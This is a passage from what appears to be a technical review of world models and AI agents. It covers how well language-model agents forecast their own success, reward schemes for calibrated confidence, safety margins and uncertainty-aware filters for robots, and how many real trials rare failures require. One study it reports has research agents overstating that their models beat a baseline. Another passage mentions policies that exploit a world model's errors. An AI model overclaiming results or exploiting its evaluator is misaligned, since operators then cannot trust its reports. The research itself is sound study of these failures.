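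Looking for bugs lowered GPT's forecasts by 11 points for repairs that worked and 12 points for repairs that failed, so it reduced overconfidence without making GPT better at telling the two apart. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by mapping GPT's original forecasts onto observed success rates. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points for working repairs and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops for failed repairs suggest that the search found some real problems, although the evidence is again too weak to be sure.

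An average forecast can match the true success rate even when the individual forecasts barely distinguish successes from failures. During the work, Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, so it must have passed the true success rate of 27%. But the AUC was only 0.52, close to chance, at both the halfway point and the last check. Confidence fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points), so an operator would have gained nothing by stopping attempts when confidence dropped.

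Agreement between models didn't mean their forecasts were right either. Before starting work, all three models forecast the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. Like the world models in an ensemble, language models can agree because they make the same mistake.

### Newer models and research forecasts

Not every language-model agent is overconfident. In *rTaste* (2026), newer agents designed experiments and forecast whether particular results would occur. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were too high on average, but those of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were too low. Overall, the agents' Brier score (lower is better) was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster that used the base rate from other experiments.

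However, the agents had no measurable advantage over an outside model that read only the original paper and a description of the planned experiments. Their Brier scores differed by 0.006, with a 95% interval that included zero. The averaged forecasts of six outside models had a Brier score of 0.179, which was better than the agents' score. The agents were also forecasting experimental results, not whether they would complete a task.

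An agent that chooses its own evidence can more easily overestimate itself. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave four agents simulated financial data and let them build a forecasting model. When the data contained nothing to predict, all four agents claimed that their model would beat a simple historical average, and they did so more often than a standard statistical test gave that result. An agent that tries many models and keeps the most promising one faces the same selection problem as a planner that keeps its highest-scoring plan.

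### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Developers can also train an agent to forecast its own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write its chance of finishing the task after every action. At the end of an attempt, each forecast $c$ earned a reward based on the outcome $Y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure):

$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2$$

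This is 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score, so the expected reward is highest when $c$ equals $p$, the true chance of success given what has happened so far. If the chance is 20%, an agent that states 20% gets an average reward of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for stating 0% and 0.75 for stating 50%. With a reward of $1-|c-Y|$, the agent would instead average 0.80 for stating 0% and only 0.68 for the correct 20%, so training would push it towards false certainty.

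In training on live attempts, Hathidara added a further term to each version of the reward. One such term, $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, discourages forecasts near 0% and 100%, but it also changes which forecast earns the most. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives

$$c = \frac{p+0.2}{1.4}$$

An agent with a 20% chance of success then does best by stating 29%, and an agent with no chance does best by stating 14%. The results fit this calculation. Expected calibration error, the average difference between forecasts and observed success rates across groups of similar forecasts, was about 0.11 for the two versions with this term and about 0.05 for two versions that instead rewarded forecasts for differing from the average for the task.

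The agent practised on household tasks in ALFWorld, making six attempts at each task in a batch. Hathidara compared the four versions with the untrained agent and with one rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format. Training didn't improve the agent's success rate, which stayed at about 20% of attempts.

### How far a base rate can go

Across all steps, the untrained agent had a calibration error of 0.42 and a Brier score of 0.250. Training brought these down to between 0.05 and 0.12 and between 0.044 and 0.054. But failed attempts last longer and contain more forecasts, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that wrote "5.7%" every time would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of

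$$0.057 \times 0.943 \approx 0.054$$

The best trained version beat this by only 18%. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. A proper scoring rule rewards an agent for making more accurate predictions than the base rate, but an agent that can't tell which of its attempts are more likely to succeed scores best by always predicting the base rate.

The AUC is better evidence that the agent learned something more. Over the first three steps, it rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the format-only version. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. Restricting the comparison to early steps matters because an agent can infer from a high step count that it is probably stuck. Over whole attempts, a score based only on the step number predicted success at least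 as well as the trained agents did.

Most of the improvement came from recognising difficult tasks sooner. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the trained agents weren't measurably better at telling them apart. Such an agent might warn an operator that a task is hard, but its early confidence would be a poor guide to which of six attempts to keep. Training didn't help much in choosing which tasks to attempt either. When the operator attempted only the half of the tasks in which the agent was most confident early on, the success rate was about 35% to 36%, no higher than with the untrained agent.

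Hathidara repeated the training in another text game, TextWorld. There the agent did get better at telling, in the first few steps, which attempts at the same task would succeed, and its success rate rose from 15% to 26%. This shows that the method can work in a second environment. It doesn't show that the skill transfers, because the agent was trained in TextWorld before being tested there. Hathidara also ran each version of the live training only once.

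### Learning more from surprising results

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, used an agent's forecasts to decide how much it should learn from each attempt. After the agent acts but before it gets any feedback, it predicts success or failure, or states that it is unsure. Apart from the unsure cases, each attempt falls into one of four groups:

| | Agent succeeded | Agent failed |
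|---|---|---|
| Agent predicted success | Confident success | Overconfident failure |
| Agent predicted failure | Underconfident success | Aware failure |

When the prediction is wrong, the method multiplies the attempt's usual training loss by $1+\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 1$ the attempt counts twice as much. The agent earns no reward for the prediction itself. Zhang and colleagues expect training on these attempts to improve both acting and predicting, since the same language model does both.

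They tested this on science questions with the language model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. After ordinary training, 34.2% of the attempts that the agent expected to succeed failed. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this fell to 20.9%. To check whether the choice of attempts mattered, they ran two controls, giving the same extra weight to random attempts, which left the rate at 33.3%, or to all failures, which lowered it to 25.0%. Average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.7% with extra weight on surprising attempts and to 65.4% with extra weight on random ones, so the method's advantage over random weighting was in the agent's predictions of success.

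The results were weaker on a set of tool-use tasks. The rate was 40.7% after ordinary training, 36.3% with random attempts, and between 33.6% and 38.2% with surprising attempts, depending on α.

The base rate also complicates these results, because the agent rarely predicted failure on these tasks, and an agent that always predicts success becomes more accurate by succeeding more often. On the science questions, ordinary training cut the share of wrong predictions from 70.9% to 35.2%. The further fall to 21.8% with $\alpha = 0.5$ is much larger than the gain in average accuracy, so the agent may also have learned to predict its results better. But the main measures don't compare the agent with one that always makes the same prediction.

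On a task with several turns of conversation, the agent was more often underconfident than overconfident. Between 13.8% and 34.5% of its turns were underconfident successes, depending on the training method, while 4% to 5% were overconfident failures. With $\alpha = 1$, a standard reinforcement learning method produced correct predictions 87.8% of the time, up from 83.5%. With $\alpha = 2$, the agent learned to predict failure almost every time, yet 84.0% of its predictions were still correct. It also had the lowest rate of overconfident failure because it rarely predicted success.

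Zhang and colleagues found similar benefits with a larger language model and with a different model playing the user. They didn't test whether an agent trained on one kind of task made better predictions on another.

### Simulating actions before choosing

Some language-model agents predict the consequences of actions before choosing one. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose up to eight actions at each step and predict in writing what each would lead to. The agent then gave each action a score $C$ from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), based on how far it expected the action to advance the task and what could go wrong. It made its final choice with the help of a weight for each action, proportional to $e^{-C/10}$.

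With the language model Gemma 4, an agent that considered eight actions per step and predicted their results succeeded on 65.7% of 134 ALFWorld tasks. A simpler agent that proposed one action at a time, without predicting its result, succeeded on 20.1%. Most of the gain remained when the new agent considered only one action per step (60.4%), and the difference of seven tasks between one action and eight could easily be chance. The new agent also had a memory of earlier attempts, but it still reached 56.7% when that memory was removed. These tests don't isolate how much the predictions contributed. On science tasks with another language model, Qwen3.5, the new agent did slightly worse than the simpler one.

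An accurate simulator doesn't guarantee better choices either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in an exact copy of the environment. Most of the nine language models they tested did worse on average with this copy, though the GPT-5 models did not. Agents often didn't use the simulator, or misinterpreted its results. Lu and colleagues' agent avoids part of this problem because it predicts at every step, so it doesn't have to decide when a prediction would help.

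Both studies measured whether agents completed their tasks, but neither shows that simulation made the agents' forecasts of success more accurate. In Lu and colleagues' method, the weights depend only on the differences between costs. The costs, like the V-JEPA planners' scores, can therefore help an agent choose well without predicting whether it will succeed.

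## Deciding when to trust an imagining agent where failure is costly

A policy can stay within every safety limit in its world model and still exceed them in the real task. If a failure could injure someone or wreck expensive equipment, an operator needs either a reliable bound on the model's error or real trials that don't depend on the model. Theory provides such a bound, but it can be too loose to use. Real trials are more convincing, but it takes thousands of them to rule out a rare failure.

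### A safety margin from the model's errors

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains teams of agents in a world model that predicts cost as well as reward. Cost measures harm, such as units lost in StarCraft or time steps in which a simulated robot breaks a speed limit. The policies learn from imagined cost, but the limit on cost applies in the actual game or robot simulator, which counts as the real system here.

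Over the $H$ steps that the agents imagine, the difference between the two costs is exactly

$$\text{real cost} - \text{imagined cost} = \sum_{k=1}^{H}\big[\gamma^{k-1}\,x_k + \gamma^{k}\,y_k\big]$$

At step $k$, the real cost exceeds the predicted cost by $x_k$ on average. The term $y_k$ measures how much the model's error about the next state changes the predicted later cost. This is the earlier return-gap formula applied to cost, with the sign reversed so that a positive gap means the agent underestimates harm.

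Suppose the average cost error is at most $\epsilon_c$ per step, and the model puts at most a share $\epsilon_P$ of its probability on the wrong next states, again on average. With the study's settings (γ = 0.99 and 14 steps), the gap can't exceed

$$\Delta = 13.1\,\epsilon_c + 83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the range of possible costs in one step. This gives a safety margin. If the limit on real cost is 25 and the gap is at most 4, a policy with an imagined cost of 21 or less is certain to meet the limit.

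To use this rule, a developer has to bound both errors in the states the policy visits in the real system. That requires real data from the policy or from sufficiently similar ones. Shmueli and Shperberg used stored experience. For the simulated robots, they estimated a cost error of at most 0.004 per step, which adds only 0.05 to the margin.

The experiments didn't yield a useful bound on the transition error. On HalfCheetah, with two agents controlling the running robot, the upper estimate was 0.73 per agent. Any value above 0.16 makes the margin larger than the biggest gap any model could produce. The true error may be far smaller, because this estimate is above zero even for a perfect model, but the data couldn't establish that it is.

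The margin would be useful only with a very accurate model. In the experiments, the limit of 25 applied to an episode of 1,000 steps, or about 0.33 per 14-step window. If the cost error takes up 0.05 of that, a transition error of just 0.33% would use up the rest.

Shmueli and Shperberg also compared imagined and real cost directly, and the model underestimated real cost in 17 of 18 runs. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 25, the shortfall averaged 35% of real cost, but it was 4%, 23% and 68% in the three runs. If a shortfall of 35% held for a whole episode, an imagined cost of 21 would mean a real cost of about 32.

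The method uses real episodes to decide how heavily the policy should weigh cost against reward. On HalfCheetah, real cost averaged 10.2 with this method and 87.0 when imagined cost set the weight. Each average covers three runs, and the runs using imagined cost varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

This correction works only after real costs have occurred. On a four-legged robot with the same limit of 25, average cost reached 83 during training before it fell below the limit. Shmueli and Shperberg note that when no violation is tolerable, the agent also needs a safeguard that checks each action beforehand.

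### Filters that treat uncertainty as danger

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safeguard of this kind built from a world model. The filter learns a safety value for each state, which estimates how close the robot would come to failure even if it took the best actions to avoid failing. When the robot's policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state. The robot carries out the action if that state's safety value is high enough; otherwise, a fallback policy chooses a safer one.

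The filter learns its safety values in imagination, so it inherits the model's mistakes. In one example, the training data contained no images of a car entering a forbidden area. When the model imagined the car driving into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so a filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

Seo and colleagues addressed this with an ensemble of small networks, whose disagreement, $u$, serves as a warning. The filter then uses the safety score

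$$\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where a negative score counts as a failure and κ is a positive scaling factor. The first term is negative when the model recognises a failure in state $z$, such as a fallen tower. The second is negative when disagreement exceeds the threshold ε. The fallback policy therefore steers away from both recognised failures and situations that the model doesn't know. MOReL also treated unfamiliar states as failures, but only during training, whereas this filter can override a real robot's actions.

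To set the threshold for a robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues used 30 recordings that the model hadn't trained on. They chose a value so that, in at least 90% of new recordings of the same kind, at least 90% of the steps should fall below it. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

In the main test, a real robot arm replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had knocked the tower over. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and in 8% with a filter that accounted for it. The test included no safe sequences, so it doesn't measure how often the filter would interrupt one.

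A simulated task gives a better idea of how much is lost. The robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Recognised failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Recognised failures and lack of knowledge | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
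| Recognised failures and a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

The cruder measure doesn't separate lack of knowledge from randomness. It prevented slightly more failures, but the robot succeeded less often with it than with no filter.

The study doesn't count how many of the replaced actions would have been harmless, so the unfinished runs are the clearest sign of excessive caution. The number of unfinished runs also depends on the policy. With a policy that had learned by imitating safe demonstrations, the preferred filter cut failures from 44% to 15%, but unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28% and successes rose only from 52% to 57%.

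Seo and colleagues also tested a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty like those used for the offline agents. It failed in 63% of runs without the filter and 26% with it, so penalising uncertainty during training did not remove the need to check actions as the robot worked.

### How many real trials a rare failure takes

Even the better filter left a failure rate of 20% in the simulated task, so an operator still has to measure how often the whole system fails. If each attempt fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent attempts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

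$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Fifty clean trials show only that the robot's failure rate is probably below 6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if the test plan allows for one failure. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a test after each failure until the result looks good makes the bound unreliable.

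To have a good chance of passing, a robot also has to be much more reliable than required. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it will complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it will do so 74% of the time.

The trials have to be independent and resemble the intended use. Ten attempts from each of 300 starting positions provide less evidence about new positions than one attempt from each of 3,000. If developers retrain the policy, the old trials no longer measure the new policy's failure rate.

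Running the trials in the world model is much cheaper, but 3,000 imagined trials without a failure only bound the failure rate in the model. If the model is missing a hazard, more imagined trials won't reveal it.

### Correcting imagined trials with real ones

Imagined trials can still make a small number of real ones more informative. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a method that runs some trials twice, once in reality and once in simulation from the same starting conditions. The average difference between the two results then corrects a much larger set of simulated trials:

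$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Here $f$ is a simulated result and $Y$ a real one, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first average is over $N$ simulated trials and the second is over $n$ pairs.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 85% of 10,000 imagined trials. In 100 further paired trials, it succeeds 80 times in imagination and 60 times in reality. The correction is −20 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 65%. This is higher than the 60% in the real trials because the imagined success rate was also lower in the paired trials (80% rather than 85%), which suggests that their starting conditions were slightly harder than average.

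The precision of the estimate depends on whether the two versions succeed on the same trials. If all 60 real successes were also imagined successes, the standard error is about 4.0 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 73%. The real trials alone would give a standard error of 4.9 points, and it would take about 150 of them to bring that down to 4.0.

If real and imagined successes were unrelated, about 48 trials would succeed in both versions, 32 only in imagination and 12 only in reality. The standard error would be 6.3 points, so the operator would do better to ignore the model. More imagined trials wouldn't help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

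Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a real robot arm that moved toy kitchen items. They used a physics simulator rather than a learned world model, and gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated scores, the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision. With a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer. In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation did not help.

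Rare failures still require large samples, even with this correction. If all 100 pairs succeed in both imagination and reality, the correction and the simple standard error for the pairs are both zero. But up to 3% of attempts could still succeed in imagination and fail in reality. Badithela and colleagues avoid this false certainty by using intervals that remain valid for small samples.

The method also assumes that the paired trials and the additional imagined ones represent the same conditions. A robot might move from a laboratory to a warehouse full of shiny packages, where the model still predicts 85% success and the old correction again gives 65%, but the robot really succeeds only 30% of the time. The calculation would not reveal the error, so the operator needs new paired trials in the warehouse. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same correction for fine manipulation,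 avoids this mismatch by drawing all test conditions from one distribution and choosing at random which ones to repeat on the real robot.

### Testing robots in video world models

Physics simulators take a lot of work to set up, so researchers increasingly test robot policies in video models that predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy reacts to the generated images, and a person or another model judges whether it succeeds.

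In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted the video model Veo to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. They compared imagined and real attempts on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The predicted success rates ranked the versions accurately but were lower than the real ones.

Rank agreement can be perfect even when every forecast is wrong. If three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time and the model predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the rank correlation is 1. A developer could use these predictions to choose the best policy, but an operator who requires 70% success would wrongly reject it. If the real and predicted figures were swapped, the operator would accept a policy that fails 60% of the time.

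*GigaWorld-1* (2026) nevertheless uses the correlation between predicted and real success rates as its main measure. Other studies also emphasise this correlation, including *PlayWorld* (2026), which trains its model on a robot's unsupervised play; *ProWorld* (2026), which predicts the robot's joint state along with the video; and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which also learns from failures. *DreamTrue* reports both rank agreement and the size of the errors.

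| Study | Reference for success rates | Correlation | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real trials per policy | 0.877 | Each real rate has a standard error of up to 11 points |
| *ProWorld* | Real success rates of three policies on four tasks | 0.95 | Few policies |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 90 real sessions for each of six policies | 0.983 | The policies didn't react to the generated images |
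| *DreamTrue* | A physics simulator, 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty | 0.937 (ranks) | No real robot |

A high correlation across several tasks may also arise partly because the model distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. Such a model could still be poor at choosing between two policies for the same task.

The direction of the error also varies between models. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they really were, although that comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy. Such overestimates can occur when the video model turns a missed grasp into a successful lift. DreamTrue's baseline model made this mistake most often where policies rarely succeeded. DreamTrue reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Its average bias was 0.4 points, so its overestimates and underestimates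 mostly cancelled out.

Veo's predictions were too low and other models' were too high, so no standard adjustment would work for all of them, and each model needs its own paired trials. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that how well predictions match real results depends on which policies researchers test. A model that ranks familiar policies well may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits the model's errors. A policy trained inside the same video model would therefore be a harder and more relevant test for an imagining agent.

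### What vehicle rules require of simulated evidence

Regulators of automated vehicles have already had to decide when simulation counts as safety evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. One part covers the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", the simulation software that a manufacturer uses to validate its system. According to Validas' *Digital Twin Qualification*, a company guide to these requirements, manufacturers must ensure that their simulations represent real conditions accurately, and must check both the code and its calculations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026.

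A UN regulation on driver assistance systems takes a similar approach. It specifies physical tests and sets out principles for assessing the credibility of simulations. Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must also justify the simulator.

Validation would be harder with a learned world model, because most of its errors come from its training data rather than its code. A manufacturer could verify every line of the program and still have a model in which a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and never comes out. Most of the evidence would have to come from comparisons with physical tests. These would need to check absolute failure rates as well as rankings, because the safest of several vehicles may still be too dangerous to approve.

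### When real trials are dangerous too

Thousands of real trials could cause the injuries that testing is meant to prevent, so it makes sense to start in imagination, where a world model can help find hazards even if its probabilities are wrong. Google DeepMind's team used Veo to generate scenes with possible dangers. In one, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team reproduced both kinds of behaviour with real robots, using props so that nobody's hand was at risk. Finding no hazards in imagination would be much weaker evidence than finding some, because the model may be unable to generate the dangerous scenes.

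Operators can then limit the harm from real trials by introducing the robot in stages. Suppose it first completes 300 trials without a failure at low speed with foam blocks, which puts its failure rate below about 1%. If that rate is the same with normal equipment, the next 3,000 trials could include up to 30 failures. A supervisor who catches 90% of them would miss up to three. The operator can decide beforehand whether three failures would be acceptable and, if not, lengthen the first stage or make the second less hazardous.

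The supervisor's interventions have to count as failures of the robot, even if nobody gets hurt. Otherwise, the trials measure how safe the robot is with a supervisor and can't justify removing the supervisor. Each stage also changes the conditions, so results with foam blocks can't establish how the robot will handle glass. The operator needs new paired trials at every stage and should return to an earlier stage if failures become more common.

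Falling back on a human also requires the robot to detect when it needs help. Seo and colleagues added a rule that stops the robot and calls for a person if even the fallback action leads to a state where the networks disagree too much. In their demonstrations, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour but stopped when the scene looked very different from its training data. They don't report how often this rule misses a dangerous situation.

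Stopping must also be safe. A robot arm can usually freeze above a table, but a drone can't stop its motors in mid-air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. A driver can take over only if there is enough time, so the UN regulation on driver assistance requires drivers to monitor the road and the system at all times.

Some failures are too serious to risk even once, even under supervision. The operator therefore can't collect the real trials needed to rule them out, and imagined trials can't replace them. Protection has to come from something that doesn't depend on the world model, such as a physical barrier or a fixed limit on the robot's speed and force.
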